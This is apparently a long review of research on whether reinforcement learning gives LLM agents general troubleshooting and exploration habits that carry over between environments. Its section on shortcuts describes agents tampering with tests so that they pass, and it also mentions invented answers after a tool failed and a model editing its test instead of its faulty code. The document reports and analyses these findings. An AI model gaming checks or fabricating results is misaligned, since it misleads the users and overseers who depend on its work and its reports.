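| Exploring model | Checkpoints discovered | Effect of its summary on task success (percentage points) |
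|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Rewarding task success alone made both small models explore less. Poor exploration could also be worse than none, since a thin or repetitive summary slightly lowered the second agent's success rate.

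Part of the drop may occur because a model that has only ever worked towards goals stops when it has none. In one simulated bedroom, the task-trained agent looked around once and declared that it was done. This would not prove that it explores badly when it gets stuck on a task.

However, task-trained agents also behaved poorly in the tasks they failed. Ye and colleagues report a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and an error-recovery rate of 0.0% in these runs. One agent that had to cool a mug in a fridge spent its last five steps repeating the same command, although it was not standing at the fridge and the environment returned "Nothing happens." each time.

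Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that RL improves recovery. Ye and colleagues counted only failed runs, which excludes every case where the agent recovered and then succeeded. The feedback also differs, since a coding agent can see which tests its program fails, while an agent in ALFWorld gets no such detail. RL on tasks may strengthen recovery mainly where feedback helps the agent diagnose the error, and leave it with few ways to recover elsewhere.

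Claude Opus 4.5's high score suggests that RL doesn't inevitably lead to narrow exploration, since Anthropic presumably used a lot of RL to train that model. The small models had trained on only three environments, but this comparison doesn't establish whether larger and more varied training prevents the problem.

### Rewarding exploration directly

Ye and colleagues then added exploration to the training. For every five rollouts with a task, the model produced one without, and its reward for that rollout was its ECC. GRPO was otherwise unchanged. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with mixed training, and to 79.5% when the agent could also explore before each task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 68.4%, 70.9% and 73.1%.

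These gains are modest, but the agents' behaviour changed a lot. In failed runs, the repeated-action rate fell to 24.9% and the error-recovery rate rose to 20.1%. In the bedroom where the task-trained agent had stopped immediately, a mixed-training agent spent 49 steps and covered 87% of the checkpoints. It worked out that it could carry only one object at a time and had to pick an object up before examining it. Mixed-training agents also coped better when the researchers moved objects, changed the conditions for using them, or added decoys.

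Training on exploration alone raised Qwen3-4B's success on tasks from 23.4% to 48.7%, although the model never received a reward for completing one. Exploring seems to have taught it how these environments work, or at least which commands they accept. The best results still came from training mostly on tasks, with some exploration. In ALFWorld, five task rollouts for every exploration rollout gave 90.5% success, compared with 84.6% for tasks alone and 79.5% for the reverse ratio.

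This method is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it needs a list of checkpoints. A simulator can supply one, but ordinary software has no list of everything worth discovering. Real environments are also often too large to explore in advance. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to explore during a task, as the task requires. That would be closer to troubleshooting, where an agent usually investigates only after something goes wrong.

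Szot and colleagues avoided the need for checkpoints by making the model's attempts more varied. They were mainly concerned with tasks where every rollout fails, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce. Making the model choose actions more randomly helps little. For example, one phone task required a note whose name ended in ".txt". The agent had to pick the ending from a menu, but in 16 ordinary samples it mostly tapped slightly different spots on the file name.

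In *strategy-guided exploration*, the model first writes a short plan in words and then acts on it. The training software samples the plan with more randomness than the action, so the model aims at different things in different attempts. On the phone task, this spread the model's taps over several parts of the screen, including the menu. After a failed attempt, the software sometimes shows the model its old plan and prompts it to criticise that plan and propose another.

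With this method the coding agent reached 73% on its training problems, above the base model's ceiling of 69%. Success on unseen problems in the same environments also rose, from 22.0% with ordinary GRPO to 29.2% in coding, and from 21.9% to 36.7% on phone tasks. The agent received the prompts to criticise old plans only during training, not in the test.

"Work out why the last approach failed, and try a different one" is itself a generic troubleshooting instruction. Here it helped RL find solutions that the model would otherwise have missed. But the method barely helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which presumably could not produce useful plans.

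Another way to deal with hopeless tasks is to give the model guidance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to make the new approach reliable. The method improved results across three model families, whether the models had one attempt or 256. The guidance gives RL a first success to build on, as did the example solutions that Gandhi and colleagues gave to Llama.

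### Shortcuts that become routines

The algorithm reinforces whatever passes the check, whether or not it solves the problem. Suppose one of eight coding rollouts repairs a bug, three alter the test so that it passes, and four fail. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so all four passing rollouts have an advantage of +1. Test tampering therefore receives three-quarters of the positive reinforcement. Because tampering is usually easier than repairing bugs, it will tend to appear more often in later groups.

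Yue and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem in mathematics, where the check covers only the final answer. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable competition questions, those with a success rate below 5%. The RL-trained model answered six of these questions correctly at least once. For two of them, none of its correct answers had sound reasoning, though all would have earned full reward in training.

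This shows that a check can pass answers that a careful reader would reject. It does not prove that RL made bad reasoning more common, because the sample is tiny and the base model had the same problem with one question out of six. On easier school mathematics, where lucky guesses presumably matter less, the RL model produced at least one sound solution for 23 of the 25 hardest questions it solved.

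Agents can take many shortcuts when troubleshooting, because they can often remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. An agent can delete a failing test, hide an error message, or return a plausible number when a tool breaks. In the pyflow experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, a command that ran no tests often appeared to succeed. If a training environment had used that result as its check, RL would have rewarded agents that ran no tests.

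Shortcuts can also develop in a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained small models on simple games and found that their reasoning, varied at first, often shrank to a few fixed phrases, a pattern they call the *Echo Trap*. When the reward depended only on success, the models also wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the game. In one Frozen Lake run, the rewards within groups became nearly uniform around update 40, while the average reward was still close to its best. The average reward collapsed around update 90.

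A shortcut that always passes the check is hard for GRPO to undo. Once the model tampers with the test in all eight rollouts of a group, all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Further training on that task then doesn't push the model back toward repairing the bug unless someone changes the check.

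## What carries over from one training environment to another

A habit that RL has strengthened in one environment supports the argument from routines only if the agent also uses it elsewhere. The simplest test is to train a model in one environment and then, with no further training, test it in others it has never seen.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that meets given requirements. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. BabyAI is a grid world with short errands, such as going to a yellow ball. The other two are TextCraft, the crafting game, and ALFWorld, the simulated household. The researchers used GRPO to train a separate copy of each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in each environment, then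 tested every copy in all five.

The 7B model scored as follows, out of 100, with the environment it had trained in shown in bold:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
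| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it was trained, and the 3B model gained 51. In the other environments, the average gains were 3.4 and 3.3 points. Some transfer seems real, since 28 of the 40 changes across both models were positive, but the 7B model gained only about a twelfth as much elsewhere as in its training environment.

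Even that average overstates how much carries over, because much of it comes from BabyAI, where the 7B model improved by 10.6 points on average after training in other environments. Excluding BabyAI as a test environment, the 7B model's average gain was under 2 points. Neither model gained anything on average in SearchQA or ALFWorld from training elsewhere.

Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, and training only on easy ALFWorld tasks raised the 3B model's score on the hard ones from 8.0 to 82.0. The models therefore probably learned mostly how a particular environment works, such as which commands it accepts and where to look for things. This crystallised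 knowledge is useful, but it is not a general way of dealing with obstacles.

### Better searching

Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, although the model had never trained on WebShop. Xi and colleagues describe a task that shows how. The untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, got many irrelevant results, and chose a product from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details, picked the relevant facts out of a long page of results, and chose the right product.

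The argument depends on this kind of transfer. The model applied generic skills, searching and reading the results, to a subject it had not practised. The gain was about a third of what the model got from training in the shop itself.

Training in SearchQA helped the model with WebShop, but both environments revolve around a search box. Training in WebShop helped much less with SearchQA, raising the score only from 31.2 to 33.3. SearchQA training also lowered the model's ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. The model got better at searching but showed no sign of becoming a better agent in general.

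### The fall after BabyAI

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They think the agent comes to depend on the list and gets worse at long chains of reasoning, so it struggles to produce valid actions in an environment without a list. If they are right, developers should be careful about giving agents too much help in training, because an agent that is always given a list of valid actions doesn't need to learn how to work them out.

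Some of the paper's results fit this explanation poorly. The 3B model trained with the same lists, and its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model still scored 44.4 on WebShop after training in SearchQA and then BabyAI. BabyAI training evidently doesn't always destroy the ability to act without a list.

A student project at Stanford University tested the explanation by training the 3B model in BabyAI twice, changing only the list. One copy received the list at every step, while the other saw only a few general examples of how to write an action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. After this training, both copies solved about one game in 80 in ALFWorld, the same as the untrained model.

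The students also removed the list during a BabyAI test. The copy that had always trained with the list scored 0.273, well above the untrained model's 0.188, so it did not depend entirely on it. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld did not help either copy.

These results make dependence on the list look less likely, but they don't rule it out. The students ran each version of the training only once, and the gains were small compared with the 25 points that Xi and colleagues got from the same model. The untrained model already scored close to zero in ALFWorld, so training could hardly have made it worse. The students also didn't test WebShop, where the big fall had occurred.

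They suggest instead that BabyAI rewards agents for acting on the nearest suitable object. One of their trained agents, which had to heat an apple in ALFWorld, went straight to the fridge, found no apple, and picked up a potato. By turn 26 it was alternating between trying to put the potato in the microwave and trying to cool it in a "refrigerator", which ALFWorld calls a fridge. Picking up whatever is close works for errands in a small grid, but a household task may require searching several rooms and remembering what has already been done.

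### When feedback says nothing useful

The potato agent kept getting ALFWorld's standard reply to a failed command, "Nothing happens." Xi and colleagues think training elsewhere did so little for ALFWorld scores partly because of this reply, the strict rules about valid commands, and a reward given only for complete success. But they classify TextCraft's rules as equally strict and its rewards as equally sparse, and the models did improve there. So the uninformative reply may matter more than the other two factors.

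*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an example of the difficulty from ALFWorld. An agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel by mistake and tried to clean it in the sink, but nothing happened. Later it found a cloth on the countertop and tried to pick it up, and again nothing happened, because it could carry only one object and was still holding the towel. ALFWorld gives the same reply when an object cannot be used at all, so the agent could not tell which problem it had.

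Most troubleshooting routines are useless here. The reply contains nothing to look up, and retrying the command fails every time. Changing one thing at a time would work, since the agent only has to put the towel down and try again, but it must first suspect that its full hand is the problem, and it can't learn this from any message or manual. It has to infer the one-object limit from its own observations, which is a small instance of fluid adaptation. One of the agents that Ye and colleagues trained to explore managed to do this.

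Xi and colleagues compare two agents whose first search in SearchQA failed. The agent trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer. The agent trained in ALFWorld, a household environment, kept sending nearly identical queries, got the same results, and failed. Its ALFWorld training probably did not cause this behaviour, because its overall SearchQA score was within two points of the untrained model's. But the training also did not teach it to change a search that wasn't working, even though ALFWorld often requires an agent to try something different.

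Agents also fail to notice that they need to troubleshoot. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types of error. In both familiar and unfamiliar environments, more than 10% were "confirmation bias", in which an agent assumed without checking that it had the answer or had completed a key step. Errors such as forgetting earlier results or repeating finished steps prevent an agent from carrying out even a simple routine properly. In WebShop, these made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

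### Following a hint and coping without one

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared helpful and unhelpful feedback in a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 lookup tools, such as one that finds the name that goes with a phone number. One copy of the model learned by GRPO and another by imitating correct solutions. The researchers then changed how the tools behaved.

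In one test, a tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming a replacement. The RL copy switched to the new tool immediately, although its training had included only basic error codes. The imitation copy often carried on as if the call had worked and made up a result. So RL had taught the model a habit of reacting to feedback, which extended to a kind of message it had not seen in training. This is good evidence for the argument from routines.

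Both copies did worse when a tool returned an empty result without warning. More training with working tools made the agents less able to adapt to these silent failures.

When a necessary tool had failed permanently and there was no alternative, the RL copy typically wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then invented an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to training, in which every task had an answer and the model never received a reward for giving up.

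Both copies also did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to be used. This time the documentation clearly stated the new order, but the agents often kept to the old one out of habit from training.

Lv and colleagues could fix many of the imitation copy's failures by adding faulty tools to its training examples, but each fix was narrow. Examples of unexpected feedback, such as a redirection to another tool, almost eliminated the loss of accuracy after a redirection, but the agent still admitted defeat in only 1.7% of hopeless tasks. Examples of hopeless tasks raised that figure to 99.2%, but left accuracy after a redirection 36.5 points below normal. This model had to learn to handle redirections and hopeless tasks separately, although a person might see both as part of a single skill, dealing with a broken tool. The result concerns imitation, and RL might teach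 both together.

### Why a box puzzle did less harm than a household

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, reported a less encouraging result than Xi and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and repeated each experiment three times. The four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck.

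The original model scored almost zero in WebShop and ScienceWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other had imitated example rollouts from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After 150 steps of RL in a single environment, success in the others had fallen in 16 of 18 comparisons. For the version that began with imitation, the changes in percentage points were:

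| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other three | Characters of text per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| ScienceWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |

The losses tended to grow with more training. Training on Sokoban for 300 steps instead of 150 nearly doubled the gain in Sokoban, to 68.4 points, and increased the average loss elsewhere from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Dependence on action lists can't easily explain these losses, because all four environments listed the available actions at every step in both training and testing.

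Part of the loss is forgetting. The version that had practised in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% there after Sokoban training, still far better than the original model's near-zero score. The version that had imitated examples from WebShop fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the examples did not include Sokoban, and after WebShop training this version's Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other version's stayed about the same. So the experiment measures how well a model keeps old skills as well as how well new ones transfer.

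Liu and colleagues were struck that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, hurt performance in ScienceWorld less than training on ALFWorld, a realistic household environment. ScienceWorld is set in a laboratory, but its tasks involve much the same handling of objects as ALFWorld's. Success in ScienceWorld fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after ALFWorld training and to 13.0% after Sokoban training, so Sokoban "transferred better" only in the sense that the model lost less.

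The researchers point to two properties of the environments. One is how much information the agent has to process at each step, measured by the length of the text. The other is how much planning a task takes, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with failures counted as 50. Sokoban is high on both. An agent that has to find the relevant facts in a long description and think several moves ahead may be less likely to settle into a shallow habit.

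The evidence for this is weak, as it comes from only four environments and Liu and colleagues themselves call it indicative. ALFWorld and Sokoban differ by only two steps in attempt length. The ALFWorld model had also learned much more in its own environment, which could explain why it lost more elsewhere. After longer training, which allows a fairer comparison, the Sokoban model was still ahead in WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5%. But its success in ScienceWorld had fallen to 9.7%, no better than the ALFWorld model's 10.0%. At least in ScienceWorld, Sokoban's earlier advantage seems to have come mainly from less training.

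### Distractors and step-by-step thinking

A more convincing test of the idea about information is to change how much the agent receives without changing the task. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to half of the training rollouts, such as extra household objects in ALFWorld or advertisements in WebShop. The agent then had to pick out what mattered, much as it would when reading a long error log.

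Adding distractors to training helped in 11 of 15 comparisons. After Sokoban training, for example, one version scored 24.8% in WebShop if it had trained with distractors and 15.0% if it had not. Performance in the training environment hardly changed. But in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model still did worse in the new environment than it had before any RL. The distractors mostly reduced the damage, and there was little sign that they created a skill that worked elsewhere.

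Reasoning in words before each action helped much more in some cases than in others. After training on ALFWorld, the version that began with imitation succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned step by step and 1.0% when it acted without reasoning first. In ALFWorld itself, the other version succeeded in 73.0% of tasks with reasoning and 77.0% without.

This is a problem for the argument from routines, which depends on automatic, low-road transfer. Agents that acted without reasoning did well in the environments they had practised in, but in others they usually did worse than agents that reasoned. The exceptions were mainly in Sokoban, where agents trained in WebShop did better without reasoning. The agents that did not reason in training could not reason in the tests either, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning mattered during training or during the tests. But it does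 suggest that using a routine in a new environment often takes some reasoning at the time.

### Conflicting results from games

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports more encouraging results. After RL training only on small Sokoban puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.0 to 19.1 in WebShop, from 9.0 to 17.6 on simplified Tetris, and at two kinds of block-stacking problem. Training on Tetris alone raised the WebShop score to 13.4. Neither game improved the model's mathematics, and its score on a coding test fell from 25.0 to 17.5 after Sokoban and to 19.8 after Tetris.

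Sokoban practice improved WebShop performance in this experiment but reduced it in the one by Liu and colleagues. The most likely reason is the models' different starting points, because Liu and colleagues' model had already practised in WebShop and could forget what it had learned. The details of the test also matter a great deal, since the same untrained Qwen model scored 7.0 in this version of WebShop and 28.6 in the one Xi and colleagues used. A model with a very low score may improve a lot just by learning to write its actions in the required format, which would count as transfer but has little to do with troubleshooting.

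Training on one game does not always transfer to a similar one. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) tested a Sokoban-trained agent in Frozen Lake, another small grid game, and concluded that transfer between games is difficult. The method did carry over from easy Sokoban puzzles to harder ones. Transfer may be easier when the model has no environment to operate. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on puzzle games also got better at algebra, where it had no new commands to learn.

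None of these agents had more than 8 billion parameters, and training lasted only 150 steps in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments and 280 in Lv and colleagues'. Small models have less general knowledge to connect one environment with another, so they may have to rely on tricks that work only in the environment where they were trained. A frontier model might need only a little practice to start using a routine it already knows from text. Companies also train frontier models in many more environments, so these results are mainly evidence about narrow training. But they do show that RL doesn't automatically produce general troubleshooting habits.

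### Practising recovery directly

Agents can learn to cope with the response "Nothing happens." if the training targets that problem. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent trained by imitation that tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, failed, and repeated the command for more than 30 steps. Another agent, which had also learned to judge whether an action was good, failed a few times to put a spoon on a table, then worked out what was wrong and corrected it.

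A simpler method is to penalise the agent for repeating actions that the environment has already rejected. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent trained this way in ALFWorld repeated its mistakes less often and more often followed a failed action with a valid one, but it did not choose valid actions more often overall. The agent had learned a routine for moving on after a failure but had not gained a better understanding of what ALFWorld allows.

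Both agents learned and used these habits in the same environment. *State2State* (2026) comes closer to testing whether such skills transfer to other environments. Its method explores an environment, then uses RL to train the model to reach the situations found there, without any human-written tasks. This usually improved the performance of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the paper reports "promising" transfer between environments. However, the main examples are ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where agents open containers and move objects in much the same way. Transfer to web pages, software projects and real devices remains untested.

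## Whether training on many varied environments changes the result

Most of the agents that transferred so little had trained in a single environment, and Barnett and colleagues would expect such agents to transfer poorly. They compare RL today with language modelling before GPT-3, when developers tuned a separate model for each task. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on far more text, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, often beating models tuned for that task. By analogy, they argue, training across thousands of varied environments should produce agents that adapt quickly to tasks they weren't trained on.

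Some of the abilities they hope for are troubleshooting habits, such as noticing earlier mistakes and persisting through hurdles instead of settling for something that looks good enough. Their main proposal is *replication training*, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from a detailed specification so that it behaves identically. Existing software could supply a huge number of such tasks, and a computer can check the results.

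Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. Raising the computing power used for RL a thousandfold, to roughly what companies use to pretrain a frontier model, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if nothing else changed. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years, about as much labour as went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, and say only that the order of magnitude is probably right.

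But this is only the number of tasks that would use up the budget. The claim that an agent trained on them would generalise depends on the analogy with GPT-3, which is weaker for replication training than for varied environments in general. GPT-3 learned from text about almost everything, while an agent that rebuilds software from a full specification gets plenty of practice at fixing its own mistakes but much less at finding out how an unknown system behaves.

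Barnett and colleagues concede some of this. They call replication tasks somewhat artificial, say that good tests take a lot of engineering, and doubt that the method would fully automate work, since strong coders may still be poor at management and planning outside software. The essay ends by advertising jobs at their company, Mechanize, for engineers to work on training environments, and the company would benefit if AI companies needed thousands of them, as forecast.

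### Two ways that more environments could help

Training on more environments can raise an agent's scores by making a new task more likely to resemble one the agent has practised (wider coverage), or by improving its performance even on tasks unlike any it has practised (better generalisation).

Test scores can easily confuse the two. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of program, and practice with one kind helps an agent only with the ten most similar kinds. After training on n kinds chosen at random, the agent can handle a share of about

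1 − 0.999ⁿ

of all programs. That is 10% after 100 environments, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Scores on randomly chosen programs that the agent never trained on would rise impressively, although each piece of practice carries over exactly as little as before.

Coverage might be enough for the weak version of the argument from routines, because people mostly want agents to work in fairly ordinary software, and AI companies can pay for environments that resemble it. But coverage doesn't help an agent with obstacles unlike any that the training environments were built to cover, which is where it would most need fluid adaptation.

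### How variety can teach an agent to learn

Variety can also produce generalisation through *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. Suppose an agent has to open a door by pressing the right one of ten buttons. If the right button is always the third, RL will make pressing the third button a habit. Now suppose the right button is chosen at random for each rollout, and the agent has to open the door five times per rollout, so always pressing the same button no longer works. An agent that searches from scratch every time needs 27.5 presses on average (5 × 5.5), while an agent that finds the button once and remembers it needs 9.5. If fewer presses earn more reward, RL will strengthen the habit of finding the button and remembering it.

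This learning takes place only in the agent's memory of the rollout. RL has stored a procedure for learning, much like the "crystallised heuristics" for exploration that the forum commenter had in mind. The agent adapts to new situations within the range of its training. But the learned procedure depends on one button opening the door and on that button staying the same, so it would fail if the door needed two buttons at once.

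DeepMind demonstrated an agent called AdA, which was not a language model, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). The researchers extended the simulated 3D worlds that Stooke and colleagues had used, adding rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere that came near a black cube might turn into a purple cube. Some of the rules were hidden, and the agent had to discover them. It got several trials at each task and kept its memory from one trial to the next.

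The researchers credit AdA's ability to adapt to three ingredients. It was trained by meta-learning with reinforcement learning on a varied range of tasks, with more than 10⁴⁰ possible. It had a large memory of the type used in language models, and an automatic curriculum picked tasks at the edge of its abilities. The agent could not adapt with an older type of memory, and it did much worse with randomly chosen tasks.

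Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that were not in its training set. A score of 1 meant matching a version of AdA that had trained further on those tasks. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks at the first trial and on 72% by the thirteenth, although its training had never given it more than six trials. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players. It tried combinations of objects until it found a solution or reached a dead end, then used what it had learned to do better in later trials.

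A larger pool of training tasks also improved AdA's test scores, especially for larger models, which seemed more prone to overfitting a small pool. But the same generator produced the training and test tasks, and the hand-designed tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules. The experiment therefore shows that AdA could discover new rules of a familiar kind, but not that it could discover rules of an altogether different kind.

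### Training language models to find things out

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, Paprika, uses ten families of tasks that require the agent to gather information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and customer service. The model made many attempts at each task, and the researchers trained it to imitate its best attempts and prefer them to worse ones. They collected the attempts before training, which takes less compute than ordinary RL but, they expect, is less effective.

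Training on all ten families raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. That gain could have come from training on the same families used in the test, so another test left out one family at a time. In one family, the agent could sample several options that paid out at different hidden rates, and had to choose the best after 20 tries. Its success rate there rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training only on the other families. This large gain seems to reflect a transferable habit of using a limited number of tries well, though that family had only one test task.

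In Mastermind, however, the gain was minimal. This is surprising because the training included Wordle, where the player also guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on how close each guess was. Tajwar and colleagues say that performance on some task families may not improve, or may even get worse, after training on others, but they expect training on more families to help.

A later experiment in *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering information from using it. The agent plays sequences of ten short games that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, it has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told whether each guess is too high or too low, but the answer is always one of three numbers: 592, 781 or 926. Halving the range takes about nine guesses and is the right routine for a single game, but an agent that notices the pattern needs at most three.

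As with the storeroom lock, an agent does better in the sequence if it goes beyond a good routine, and well-known models failed to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still halving the range in the ninth game. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a version with numbers up to 10,365. Before the tenth game, it remarked that all nine previous numbers were far below that limit, but it still opened with 5,365, the middle of the range, as it had before. Much stronger models have since come out and may do better.

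Mittal and colleagues then used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-8B on single games and another on sequences of ten games, with the second copy rewarded for its total score over the sequence. In number guessing, the untrained model averaged 2.23 points out of about 10, the copy trained on single games 3.36, and the copy trained on sequences 5.78. Over six kinds of game, training on sequences beat training on single games by an average of 39%.

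To find out what had improved, the researchers had one agent play the first few games and another play the rest using the first agent's history. The later player scored 0.7% to 17.4% more when the sequence-trained agent had played the early games than when the other agent had. Given the same history, the sequence-trained agent scored 13% to 30% more than the other agent. So in number guessing, training mostly improved how the model used information and had less effect on how it gathered it. This matters for the argument from routines because using the information is the part that requires an abstraction, in this case recognizing that the same few numbers keep coming up. RL can evidently teach a model to make simple abstractions of a type it has practised.

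It is much less clear whether this ability carries over to other games. The researchers trained one model on sequences from four kinds of game, and others on three of the four, which they then tested on the fourth. In hangman the player guesses a word letter by letter, in word ladder one word has to be changed into another through linked words, and in the secretary game the player has to pick the best of 20 candidates who appear one at a time. The average totals were:

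| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games helped every time, but only about an eighth as much as training that included the tested game. Even that improvement may not come from learning across games. The researchers compared these models only with the untrained one, so the models may just have become better players in general. In number guessing, the model trained on the other games scored 9% less in its last game than in its first, so there is no sign that it found the pattern. In the secretary game it improved by 32%, but the untrained model improved by 24%.

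Variety did help on the games used in training, where the model trained on all four did better at each game than a model trained on that game alone, by 19% on average. Models trained with only win-or-loss feedback still performed well when the test provided more information, while models that had always been shown the correct answer did worse when the test withheld it.

### From a few environments to hundreds

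Training on three games may not show what training on thousands of environments would do. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the number of environments more directly in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 small programs, each able to generate endless problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. They set 50 aside for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with each larger set including the smaller ones. The more environments a model trained on, the better it did on the 50 test environments.

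The benefit also extended to benchmarks written by other researchers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had nearly stopped improving under its original RL training. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

This is good evidence that variety helps, but the gain may come mostly from similarity between the training and test problems. The 50 test environments were a random sample from the same 400 as the training environments, so a model trained on 256 of the 400 has probably practised problems much like many of those in the test. The models also worked without tools, so nothing in an environment could break or return an error message.

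Some evidence comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper on a large tool-using model by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The company reports that it had an AI agent build 1,827 environments. The agent starts with a type of task, such as planning a trip, and fills a database with relevant information. It then writes tools for querying the database, a task that can only be solved with those tools, and a program that checks the answer. Finally, it makes the task harder step by step. In one example, a traveller who books an expensive hotel on the second day has to spend less on restaurants and sights.

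RL on these synthetic tasks alone substantially improved DeepSeek's model on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools and environments were not in the training, while RL on coding and web search alone did not. DeepSeek has its own model to promote, but this is probably the best evidence from a source that doesn't sell environments. The result still fits both explanations, because the synthetic tasks and the benchmarks both have an agent work through a set of specialised functions. The synthetic tasks may just have covered that format better than coding and search did.

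*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that in unfamiliar environments the model often checks its own work repeatedly, until its history no longer fits in its context window and the task fails. Checking is usually a good routine, but the model overused it.

### From office work to coding

Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, reports that training a model on office work improved its programming. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research, none of which required programming. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

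The model's habits changed in ways the argument from routines would predict. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of coding runs, up from 37.5%, and reread the same material less often. In one task before training, the model wrote a faulty function, and when its own test exposed the error, it changed the test instead of the function. After training, it reused a validator already in the project.

The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed and, judging by the overall scores, failed about 35 that the original had solved, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the experiment can't show that RL was responsible, because the model was first trained to imitate 3,000 successful office rollouts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have copied Kimi's habit of checking its work. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained only one model, in a single run, and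 did not compare office training with an equal amount of coding training. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

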